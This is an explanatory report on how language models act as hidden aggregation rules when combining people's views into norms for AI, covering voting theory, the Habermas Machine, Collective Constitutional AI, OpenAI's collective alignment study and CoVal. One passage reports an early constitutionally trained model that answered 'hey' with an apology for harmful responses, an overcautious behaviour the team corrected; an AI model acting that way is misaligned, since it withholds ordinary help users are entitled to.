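# Language models as hidden voting rules: how AI combines many people's views into shared norms

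## What does it mean for a language model to act as a voting rule?

Social choice theory centers on aggregation rules, which are procedures that turn many people's preferences or opinions into one collective result, such as a winning candidate or a ranking of policies. Majority voting is an aggregation rule, and so is letting one person decide for everybody. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda founded the field in eighteenth-century France, where they disagreed about how to count votes, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern mathematical form in the mid-twentieth century.

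Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do a similar job with text. A model can read several hundred written opinions and produce one statement. The organiser, meaning the person or body that chooses the model, its instructions and any aggregation rule, then presents that statement as the group's view. Some organisers use models this way to decide how AI systems should behave. But when people disagree, the result can depend on the aggregation rule as much as on the opinions, and an organiser who only asks the model to summarise what the group wants hasn't specified a rule.

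### Fifteen people and three norms

Suppose fifteen people must choose a norm for how an AI assistant handles questions about medicine doses. Under norm A, the assistant answers fully. Under norm B, it answers with cautions, and under norm C, it refuses. Each person ranks all three norms.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 5 | C | B | A |
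| 4 | B | C | A |

Theorists call a list of every participant's preferences on one question a profile. From here on, the profile stays fixed and only the counting method changes.

Plurality rule counts only first choices and elects the option with the most. A has six, C has five and B has four, so the assistant answers fully.

Instant runoff, also known as ranked-choice voting, requires a majority, here eight people. If no option has one, the rule eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, transfers those ballots to their next choice and counts again. B is eliminated, and its four ballots all go to C. C then beats A nine to six, so the assistant refuses.

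The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With three options, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. A earns 6 × 2 = 12 points. B has four first places and eleven second places, so it earns 8 + 11 = 19. C earns 10 + 4 = 14. B wins, so the assistant answers with cautions.

Condorcet proposed comparing the options two at a time. B beats A by nine votes to six and C by ten to five. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in these pairwise comparisons.

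The fifteen people's rankings were the same in every count. Plurality rule chose the norm that nine of them like least and that loses to each of its rivals head to head. Borda had already noticed that plurality could do this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. Instant runoff eliminated the one norm that a majority prefers to each alternative, because too few people put it first. The Borda count and the head-to-head test agree here, but they can pick different winners. In the encyclopedia's example, with 21 voters and four candidates, one candidate wins every head-to-head contest (the closest by 11 to 10), while another wins the Borda count by 44 points to 38. Theorists still disagree about which of the two should win.

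### When people give ratings

A ranking leaves out how strongly a person feels. If participants instead rate each option on a scale, an organiser can use rules based on those ratings. The additive rule picks the option *a* with the highest sum of ratings, *r<sub>1</sub>(a) + … + r<sub>n</sub>(a)*, where *r<sub>i</sub>(a)* is person *i*'s rating of *a*. The least-misery rule picks the option whose lowest individual rating is highest.

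*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gives an example with two people and five options in which the rules lead to different choices. The last two rows show the sums and the minimums.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

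The additive rule picks option 3, which one person loves and the other barely tolerates. The least-misery rule picks option 4, which both find middling. As Du points out, the ratings alone do not determine which option the pair should take, because somebody also has to decide how to combine them. Both rules also assume that a 4 from one person means the same as a 4 from another. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to the economics of his time.

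### Conditions on a fair rule

People's intuitions about particular results tend to conflict, so theorists compare rules by general conditions, which they call axioms.

Anonymity requires that the result not depend on who submitted which ballot, or in what order. If two of the fifteen people swap ballots, the same norm must win. Neutrality requires that the rule favour no option in advance. If A and C are swapped on every ballot, they must also be swapped in the result. Organisers sometimes give up neutrality deliberately. Jury systems presume innocence, for example, and a company could keep refusal as its assistant's default unless two thirds of participants vote to change it. The Pareto condition requires that if every participant prefers one option to another, the rule must not pick the second. In the medicine example, this excludes none of the three norms, because each is preferred to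 each of the others by at least one participant. It would exclude a fourth norm, such as "refuse and lecture the user", if all fifteen ranked it below C.

Plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count all meet these three conditions when they select a winner, so the conditions do not settle the choice between A, B and C. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible profile, satisfies anonymity and neutrality, and responds in the right direction when votes change. No equally simple theorem singles out one rule for three or more options, and Arrow proved that no method of ranking them satisfies all of a short list of conditions that each look reasonable.

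Anonymity and neutrality can also rule out a clear winner. Suppose that five of the fifteen people rank the norms A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A, and five rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by ten to five. This cycle is called Condorcet's paradox. Renaming A as B, B as C, and C as A produces the same set of ballots, except that different people cast them. A rule that treats all people alike and all options alike therefore has no basis for choosing a single winner, so it has to declare a tie or draw lots.

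### From ballots to paragraphs

Instead of casting ballots, the fifteen people could each write a paragraph about medicine doses. A language model would then receive all fifteen paragraphs, with an instruction to write one paragraph stating the norm the group would support. We call each person's paragraph a submission, the model that combines them the aggregating model, and the paragraph it returns a collective statement.

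In social choice theory, a "rule" doesn't have to involve counting or explicit instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an aggregation rule as a mapping from individual inputs to collective outputs. For example, a table can fully define majority rule by listing every possible combination of votes, one per row, with the result in the last column. A model that aggregates views fits the same description. Each set of fifteen submissions is a row, and the collective statement is the result in the last column.

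Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, draw this comparison from political philosophy, arguing that the model does for written descriptions of preferences what an aggregation function does for numerical ones. They add that summarising is already a kind of aggregating, because a summary groups similar views together and, at the limit, turns many inputs into one output. The comparison with voting is much weaker if the model only reports that six people want full answers, five want refusals and four want cautions, because it has then chosen nothing. But an assistant cannot act on a tally, so someone or something still has to turn it into an instruction, and the aggregation happens at that step.

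Nobody could write out the whole table for a model. Even if people only rank the norms, fifteen people and three norms allow 6<sup>15</sup> profiles, or about 470 billion. Anonymity reduces that to 15,504, because only the number of people behind each ranking then matters. Each way of filling in the last column is a different rule. Researchers can only sample a model's outputs and check which familiar rule fits them; that rule is the model's implicit rule. In the medicine example, a collective statement in favour of doses with warnings would fit both the Borda count and the head-to-head test, so a single output reveals little about which rule the model fits. Du also warns that a choice matching a rule's winner does not show that the model represented the rule internally or followed it.

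Machine learning has already produced a voting rule that nobody chose. Developers often train models on human comparisons. People see two answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to give each answer a single score that predicts those marks. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people want different things and the training data do not record who wanted what, this standard method combines their preferences by Borda count. The result is less surprising because the Borda count can also be computed from head-to-head contests. An option's points equal the votes it receives across all its contests, so B's 19 points are its nine votes against A plus its ten against C. If the fifteen people compared every pair of norms equally often, the learned scores would rank B first.

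In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that many machine-learning systems carry out social choice like this, often implicitly and without anyone examining the values involved. They suggest auditing such systems in terms of the classical axioms. A theorem identifies the hidden rule for comparison data, but none does so for a model that reads fifteen free-form paragraphs.

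### How a model differs from an ordinary rule

An election authority publishes its rule before anyone votes, and a losing candidate can check the count. An organiser who asks a model for "a statement that reflects the group's views" gives an instruction that A, B and C could each satisfy. The rule the model applies then depends on the configuration, meaning the combination of model, prompt, sampling settings and processing steps. Du put the two-person case above to three models and told each to choose a reasonable way of combining the ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus chose option 3, the additive winner. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose option 4, the least-misery winner.

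The output may also vary from run to run, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Du gave the models the same prompt twice for each of 250 profiles on which the additive and least-misery rules give different results. The second answer differed from the first in 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.0% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Social choice theory covers such behaviour. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) studies "social decision schemes", which are voting rules that may use chance. They assign to each profile a lottery, which is a set of probabilities over the options. A simple scheme draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. In the medicine example, that gives A a 40% chance, C 33% and B 27%. Anonymity and neutrality also apply to these schemes. As *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency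 and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) defines them, anonymity means that reassigning the ballots among the voters leaves every probability unchanged, and neutrality means that when the options are renamed, each option keeps its probability under its new name.

So chance is not a defect in itself, and in a perfect three-way cycle a fair draw is a sensible answer. But nobody set a model's odds, and an investigator has to estimate them by running the same prompt many times. This affects tests for anonymity. If reordering the submissions changed Claude Sonnet 5's choice in a fifth of cases, that alone would not be evidence that order matters, because repeating the same prompt unchanged changes the choice about as often.

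Finally, a model can write options that nobody proposed. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) observes that classical theory assumes a small set of alternatives fixed in advance. Its example is the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break, however many of them might have supported something in between. A model given the fifteen paragraphs might instead propose that the assistant give full doses for common over-the-counter medicines, add cautions for prescription drugs, and refuse only when the user has mentioned self-harm.

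That could well be a better norm than A, B or C. But no one has ranked it, so it has no Borda score, and we don't know whether it would beat B. The test for a Condorcet winner also becomes harder to apply, because "every other option" now includes every text that anybody could write. Fish and colleagues accept that a process that can produce unforeseen options must also predict what participants would think of them.

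### Norms for AI systems, and whose views count as input

Norm-setting for AI means writing the standards that govern how a system behaves. A constitution is a set of principles that a developer uses to train a model. A behaviour specification describes how the model should handle particular kinds of request. Codes of conduct set standards for the users of a platform or for the AI agents that operate on it. Public processes have already addressed such questions, including how far chatbots should adapt to a user's tastes and which rules should govern bullying in Meta's virtual-reality spaces.

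Documents like these have many clauses, and an organiser who assembles a code clause by clause could end up with a text that no participant supports, even when each separate vote is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes thirteen voters who decide on three proposals one at a time. Each proposal fails by seven votes to six, so all three are rejected, although none of the voters opposed all three.

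A separate problem is that the same majority can win every time a choice is repeated. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) illustrates this with emojis. If 60% of the people who rate a model's answers dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, standard rules that treat each answer separately will reject emojis every time. A proportional rule, which takes into account who has lost before, would allow them in roughly 40% of cases.

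All of this assumes that the opinions come from people. Actual input is what participants themselves write, rank or rate, while simulated agreement is a prediction of what they would have said. Peters describes virtual democracy, in which a preference model learns from a person's earlier choices and then votes in that person's place, so that a group can make far more decisions than its members could consider. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies "digital twins", which infer a citizen's preferences about policies the citizen has never evaluated. When the random sample was below 30%, adding model predictions gave a more accurate estimate of collective preferences than the sample alone.

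Accuracy of that kind helps an organiser learn what a population thinks, but it does not mean the population has agreed. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) emphasises "losers' consent", the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a result, and connects it with their sense of having been heard, which a prediction does not give them. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations instead of observed preferences, separates the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, and points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. It holds that an openly described simulation can be easier to contest than the norms that developers' ordinary training methods leave hidden in a model. That may be right, but it is an argument for openness, which a process with real participants can also provide.

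Many systems fall between the two. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, starts from opinions that participants wrote themselves. One model drafts candidate statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the system then combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The rule in such a system is explicit, but a model generates part of the profile, and errors in that part can matter as much as the rule. In the medicine example, if a model predicted the ballots of the four people who rank B first and wrongly gave two of them the ranking C, B, A, the Borda count and the head-to-head test would still choose B, but plurality rule would switch from A (answering fully) to C (refusing).

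## Where do language models already combine people's views on norms?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a process that turns ordinary people's views into a shared text, and language models had some part in all of them. In some, people or a published formula do nearly all of the combining. In others, a model drafts the options, merges similar ones or judges which would suit participants best. The table covers four processes.

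| Process | Source of the options | Whose judgements counted | What chose between the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine (2024) | A language model | Participants' rankings, first as a model predicted them and then as participants gave them | The Schulze method |
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Participants, with editing by staff | Participants' votes | A formula, with a cut-off that staff chose |
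| OpenAI's collective alignment study (2025) | A language model or a researcher | Participants' rankings and comments | A model's checks against participants' answers, then OpenAI's internal review |
| CoVal-core (2026) | OpenAI and participants, with rewriting by a language model | Participants' ratings | Average ratings and a compatibility check |

The Habermas Machine worked on questions of British public policy. The other three concern how AI systems should behave.

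### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind built a forerunner, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). The researchers sorted people in Britain into groups of four or five and asked them questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Each person wrote a short opinion. A language model read the group's opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements. A reward model, which scores text, then used each person's opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each draft.

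A stated formula turned the predictions into a choice. It gives each draft a group score:

*W = [(u<sub>1</sub><sup>1−α</sup> + … + u<sub>n</sub><sup>1−α</sup>) / n]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>*

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s predicted agreement, and *α* sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. When *α* = 0, the score is the plain average, so it picks the same draft as the additive rule. When *α* = 1, the score is the *n*th root of the product of the predictions. As *α* grows without limit, the formula approaches the least-misery rule. In Du's two-person example, option 3 (rated 1 and 9) beats option 4 (rated 4 and 4) by 5 to 4 when *α* = 0. The two options tie at *α* = 0.5, and option 4 wins at any higher value.

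The main version of the system used the plain average. Groups preferred its statements to those of a model that had only received a prompt more than 70% of the time. Participants also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, although those members had been giving their own views, not seeking agreement. To check that the statements depended on who was in the group, Bakker and colleagues silently left out some members' opinions. Those members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, while quality ratings barely changed.

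They also compared different values of *α* and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the least satisfied member's agreement. They note that the plain average already picked statements that suited dissenters better than the baselines' statements did, which may be why. Another possible reason is that the 16 drafts were too similar for the choice of rule to matter much. Training the drafting model on well-written statements had a larger effect on agreement (a regression coefficient of 0.40) than using the formula to pick among its drafts (0.12).

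A draft can also settle a disagreement before any formula applies. Bakker and colleagues print one randomly chosen example, on speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits in built-up areas but no change elsewhere. Another wanted lower limits generally, to cut pollution and deaths, and a third thought the limits were mostly fine. The resulting statement describes current limits as appropriate and calls for stricter enforcement near schools. It also calls for more education about the effects of driving too fast, though nobody had mentioned education. Two of the three people wanted at least some limits lowered, but the statement doesn't propose lowering any.

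Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this system into the Habermas Machine. They replaced the scores with rankings, which avoids comparing one person's scores with another's. A full round went as follows:

1. Each participant privately wrote an opinion, typically in a group of five.
2. A language model drafted candidate statements from all the opinions.
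3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. The Schulze method combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner.
5. Participants received several statements produced in this way and ranked them. The Schulze method picked the group's winner from these real rankings.
6. Participants wrote critiques of the winner. The system drafted revised statements in response, and participants ranked those too.
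7. Participants chose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

Models therefore carried out steps 2 and 3, and a formula did the combining in step 4. Step 5 applied the same formula to votes that people had cast themselves.

The Schulze method works well when a language model writes the options, because near-copies of a statement do not split its vote. Under plurality rule, three versions of "answer with cautions" could divide that norm's supporters and lose to a less popular norm that had only one version.

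Anyone with the rankings can recount this vote, but nobody can check the drafting in the same way. The system blocked exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts cover the group's range of opinion. Suppose it had handled the medicine question and every draft had recommended some form of caution. The Schulze method would then have picked the most acceptable wording of that norm, and the six people who wanted full answers would have had no draft that reflected their view. The explicit rule governs only the choice among the drafts, although in this system the simulated election raised endorsement more than any other component.

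Participants could use their critiques to object to what a draft had left out, and this seems to have helped. They preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. In a separate experiment comparing versions of the system with and without access to the critiques, participants ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher.

Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the statements gave to minority views. They converted each text into a list of numbers and located it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This supports the claim that the system did not simply side with majorities. But the measure covers only how far a text leans for or against a proposal, so it would miss a statement that took the right middle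 position but left out somebody's reasons.

In another test, 75 groups each compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and a bonus for winning, not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

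The process also changed what people thought. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, which grew by about eight percentage points. It did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Support for the initial majority position grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and support for the minority position in 20% to 26%. Agreement rose similarly in a "virtual citizens' assembly" of 200 people chosen to match the British population. Whether the process counts as deliberation is a separate question. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the values that the designers built into the process.

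An organiser who gives a chatbot people's opinions and asks it to find common ground is doing something like step 2 alone, without the predicted or real votes.

### Collective Constitutional AI

A year before the *Science* paper on the Habermas Machine, Anthropic tried a process in which people and a formula combined the public's views. Anthropic trained its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a grader model compares two answers against a written principle and training favours the one that fits better. Anthropic's own employees had compiled those principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, asked members of the public to write an alternative set.

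For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who were somewhat familiar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them drawn from Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each.

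Collective Intelligence Project staff then moderated the statements using criteria they had set in advance. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not meet, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity. They kept 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

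*GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)*

This scoring can rank statements differently than overall support does. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300. A statement with 98% support in the larger group and 65% in the smaller has 88% support overall and scores 0.64. Another, with 86% support in both groups, has less support overall but scores 0.74. The lowest score that made it into the constitution was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have gone in.

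*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper on AI and legal theory, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Principles with wide support did win, as the paper says, but a bare majority was far from enough. Because neither group's level of support could exceed 100%, a statement needed at least 72% support in both groups. The formula protected the smaller of the two groups that the software found, but not a minority whose members were scattered across both.

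Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly to keep the training method working. If Anthropic's constitution had contained fewer ideas, fewer public statements would have qualified.

People did the remaining work by hand. They merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form that the training method needed, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". According to Anthropic's October 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI*, the team merged statements because repeated ideas might have gained extra weight by accident, as participants had not all seen each other's statements. But keeping the duplicates would in one sense have preserved majority opinion better, and the team was unsure that it had made the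 right trade-off.

The constitution often didn't address issues on which the two groups disagreed. One statement said the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another said it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Anthropic left out both because neither had enough support in both groups. A model trained on this constitution will still be asked questions on which those values conflict, and the public vote provides no instruction for answering them.

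The language model was used after the text was finished, to grade pairs of answers against the principles. Anthropic also had to decide how much weight to give different kinds of training data. An early version of the trained model answered "hey" with an apology for its harmful previous responses. The team reduced the weight on harmlessness data, and the behaviour improved. Participants did not vote on this change, which affected how the model balanced caution against helpfulness.

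Huang and colleagues trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, and the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The public model showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions of a standard test and performed about equally well on language and mathematics. These results show that public principles could produce a usable model, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed them.

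### What replaced the older constitution

Anthropic has since replaced the constitution used as the baseline in this experiment. The new one, introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), is a long document that explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them, whereas the old one listed separate principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document "the final authority" on its vision for Claude.

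*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists a small group of authors, including several Claude models, and thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the acknowledgements name fifteen outside contributors, two of them Catholic clergy. These people reviewed a draft but were not a sample of the public, and the credits mention no vote like the one in 2023. Language models did contribute to the text, but there is no stated rule for how their suggestions, or the reviewers' comments, affected it.

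Anthropic has since consulted people on a larger scale. Its *Societal Impacts* page describes a March 2026 study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users discussed how they use AI and their hopes and fears about it. The company uses such research to change Claude's behaviour. But the study appeared two months after the January 2026 constitution, and the company did not ask users which principles Claude should follow. Public input therefore has no documented role in that constitution.

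### OpenAI's collective alignment study

In August 2025 OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a study of how well its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, matched public opinion. The study had about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English.

Each participant saw between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. Language models had written all four answers, three of which were meant to represent different opinions about the best response. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and rated criteria for a good answer. They did not read or vote on the Spec.

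To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, and told it to rank the same answers according to the document. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

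The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, not support for the Spec itself. Many of the Spec's sentences allow several interpretations. OpenAI's example is a sentence telling the model to generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker had earlier training on human preference data, which probably influenced its interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec's wording. Because the figure is an average across participants, it also doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement was spread evenly or concentrated among people with similar views.

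OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In the "fully-automated loop", a reasoning model examined cases where the ranker disagreed with participants and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker applied each amended version, and the system kept the changes that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. Language models therefore wrote the proposals and produced the rankings used to choose among them. The goal of closer agreement with participants was explicit, but no stated rule determined which of their objections became proposals.

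OpenAI tried two versions of this loop, one that read conversations in large batches and one that read them one at a time. Their proposals overlapped substantially, which is somewhat reassuring about the procedure, but both versions depended on the ranker. OpenAI states that the results can change with the base model. Two organisers with the same public input and starting documents could therefore end up with different amendments if they chose different models.

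In the "human-first loop", a researcher read the participants' responses as a whole and proposed the changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or did not address it. The researcher caught things that the automated loop missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a person cannot read everything that a much larger group writes, and OpenAI expects this approach to work less well as numbers grow. The loop also relied mainly on one person's judgement to combine the participants' views, and that judgement is no easier to state as a rule than a model's.

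OpenAI's staff had the final say over both loops. They reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered the company's safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that would not show up in individual conversations, such as mass political manipulation. Changes to the highest-ranking parts of the Spec were less likely to pass. There may be good reasons for such a review, since participants had judged one conversation at a time and had not been asked about effects on society. But it made the public's rankings non-binding evidence for a company decision.

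OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants. It lists this among the study's limitations, along with the concern that people may find a heavily automated process hard to interpret and therefore less legitimate. In the Habermas Machine study, participants ranked the finished statements.

### CoVal

In January 2026 OpenAI published more material from this study in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which released the criteria that participants used to judge answers. For each prompt, a participant rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could write others. Only the author of an added criterion rated it, because other participants never saw it.

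Language-model classifiers first removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as a request to "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Hitzig and colleagues produced two versions of the data that treat disagreement very differently.

CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria with their ratings, an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt. It retains spelling mistakes and any criteria that contradict each other. Apart from the cleaning, people's views are not combined until somebody applies a scoring formula.

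CoVal-core is short enough to serve as guidance for a single answer. To build it, language models and human reviewers first rewrote every criterion as something an answer should do. For example, "hints that the poor are lazy", with a negative rating, would become an instruction not to hint that. They then merged criteria that expressed the same idea and adjusted the ratings. Finally, they selected up to four mutually compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts ended up with four.

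The selection rule is partly explicit. Average ratings are easy to calculate, and favouring the criteria with the highest averages is close to the additive rule. But someone or something also has to decide whether two criteria express the same idea and whether they conflict, and there is no formula for either decision.

In one published example, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. CoVal-full includes a criterion that the answer should state a clear moral objection and another that it should keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. Both had positive average ratings, but CoVal-core includes neither. Under its criteria, the answer should warn about legal risks, challenge sexist stereotypes, describe the business advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging men-only advertising. Most participants might well accept that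 list, but someone who read only CoVal-core would not know that people had disagreed about tone.

Merging can also change the emphasis. For a question about universal basic income (UBI), one criterion in CoVal-full is to take seriously the possibility that such payments reduce the incentive to work. Another is a suggestion to consider payments that prevent starvation but do not cover all living costs, so that the incentive remains. The core version combines the worry and a possible answer to it in a single criterion on work incentives, "including how subsistence-level UBI designs can preserve incentives".

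Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool", because it prioritizes the strongest signals. The selection also runs separately for each prompt, so a minority with consistent views could lose on one prompt after another, much as the people who like emojis do in Peters's example.

In a follow-up study on 140 prompts, the two versions ranked pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time, which suggests that the pruning made little difference there. But all the answers in that study were either the crowd's original favourite or rewrites of it. Answers that appealed mainly to a minority would have been a harder test.

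## Which rule does a model follow when nobody names one?

To find a model's implicit rule, a researcher needs profiles on which known rules pick different winners. If the rules agree, the model's choice can't distinguish between them.

Cases in which two rules disagree can be rare. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares the additive rule with the Nash product, which multiplies people's ratings instead of adding them. In its generated cases, three equal groups would each gain something from each of three proposals. When each gain could be 1, 51 or 101, the two rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 cases, or 0.8%. When it could be any number from 1 to 101, they disagreed in about 17%. A model that adds and a model that multiplies would therefore choose the same proposal in almost all random cases of the first kind.

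### Inferring a rule from choices

Economists have used the same method on people. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) showed subjects how each member of a group of five ranked three options, then asked the subjects to choose on the group's behalf.

Suppose three people rank the medicine norms C, B, A (refuse, caution, answer fully) and two rank them A, B, C. A scoring rule gives one point for a first place, *s* points for a second place and none for a last place. The Borda count sets *s* at 0.5. C gets 3 points, A gets 2 and B gets 5*s*, so B wins if *s* is above 0.6. Now suppose four people rank the norms C, B, A and one ranks them A, B, C. C gets 4 points, so B wins only if *s* is above 0.8. Someone who picks B for the first group and C for the second is acting as if a second place were worth between 0.6 and 0.8 of a first place.

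Ambuehl and Bernheim used 17 profiles like these. They worked out what each of 22 rules would choose on all 17, a pattern they call the rule's fingerprint, and matched each subject's choices to the closest fingerprint.

This method can only find rules on the researcher's list, and no list is complete. For five people and three options, there are about 3 × 10<sup>35</sup> possible rules, even counting only those that treat all people alike and all options alike. Ambuehl and Bernheim also grouped subjects by their choices alone, to see whether they had missed a common rule. They found one such rule that more than 2% of subjects seemed to use, and it differed from a listed rule on a single profile. Nobody has reported a similar check for the language models discussed below.

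Some rules are also harder to identify than others. *Learning to Elect* (2021) cites a proof that scoring rules can be learned efficiently from examples, while rules based on head-to-head comparisons can require exponentially many examples.

Even a perfect match does not show that a model computed the rule. Du's two-person example from the start of this report has an additive winner, option 3 (rated 1 and 9), and a least-misery winner, option 4 (rated 4 and 4). Du labels them C and D. Several other rules also pick one of these two options:

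| Rule | Option 3 | Option 4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (sum of ratings) | 10 | 8 | Option 3 |
| Most pleasure (highest single rating) | 9 | 4 | Option 3 |
| Least misery (lowest single rating) | 1 | 4 | Option 4 |
| Nash product | 9 | 16 | Option 4 |
| Borda count, with ties split | 5 | 6 | Option 4 |

A model that chose option 3 may have added the ratings or picked the option with the 9. A model that chose option 4 may have protected the less satisfied person, multiplied the ratings, or preferred an option that both people rated equally. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing more profiles, but only if they think of the explanations first.

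Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured the Nash product over the additive rule when the two disagreed. If GPT-4 had been multiplying, it should also have picked the winner when both rules gave the same one. In the cases built from 1, 51 and 101, it did so no more often than chance, except when the prompt described how to calculate the product but not the sum. It beat chance in the cases with more varied numbers. So something other than either rule was probably influencing its choices. The human participants also favoured the Nash product, but Moore and colleagues doubt that people were doing the multiplication in their heads.

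Written opinions add further possible explanations. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a model without an explicit rule for resolving conflicts may favour assertive wording or roles that appear often. If the people who wanted full answers about medicine doses also wrote most forcefully, a model that responded to forcefulness could appear to follow plurality rule.

### What three recent models chose

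Du avoided the problem of wording by giving models only numbers. The August 2026 study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in two experiments. In both, two people had to choose one of five options together. The first experiment used random whole-number ratings from 0 to 10. The second used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, from half a star to five stars, for pairs of users who had rated the same five films.

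Each experiment had 1,000 profiles. In 600 of them, the additive and least-misery rules had different winners. In another 200, both people had the same favourite, and in the last 200, their favourites differed but the two rules still had the same winner.

Du also varied who had authority over the rule. In the unspecified condition, the user only asked for a joint recommendation. In the retained condition, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to ask before recommending anything if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the delegated condition, the user told the model to choose a reasonable way of combining the preferences, make a recommendation and briefly explain the approach.

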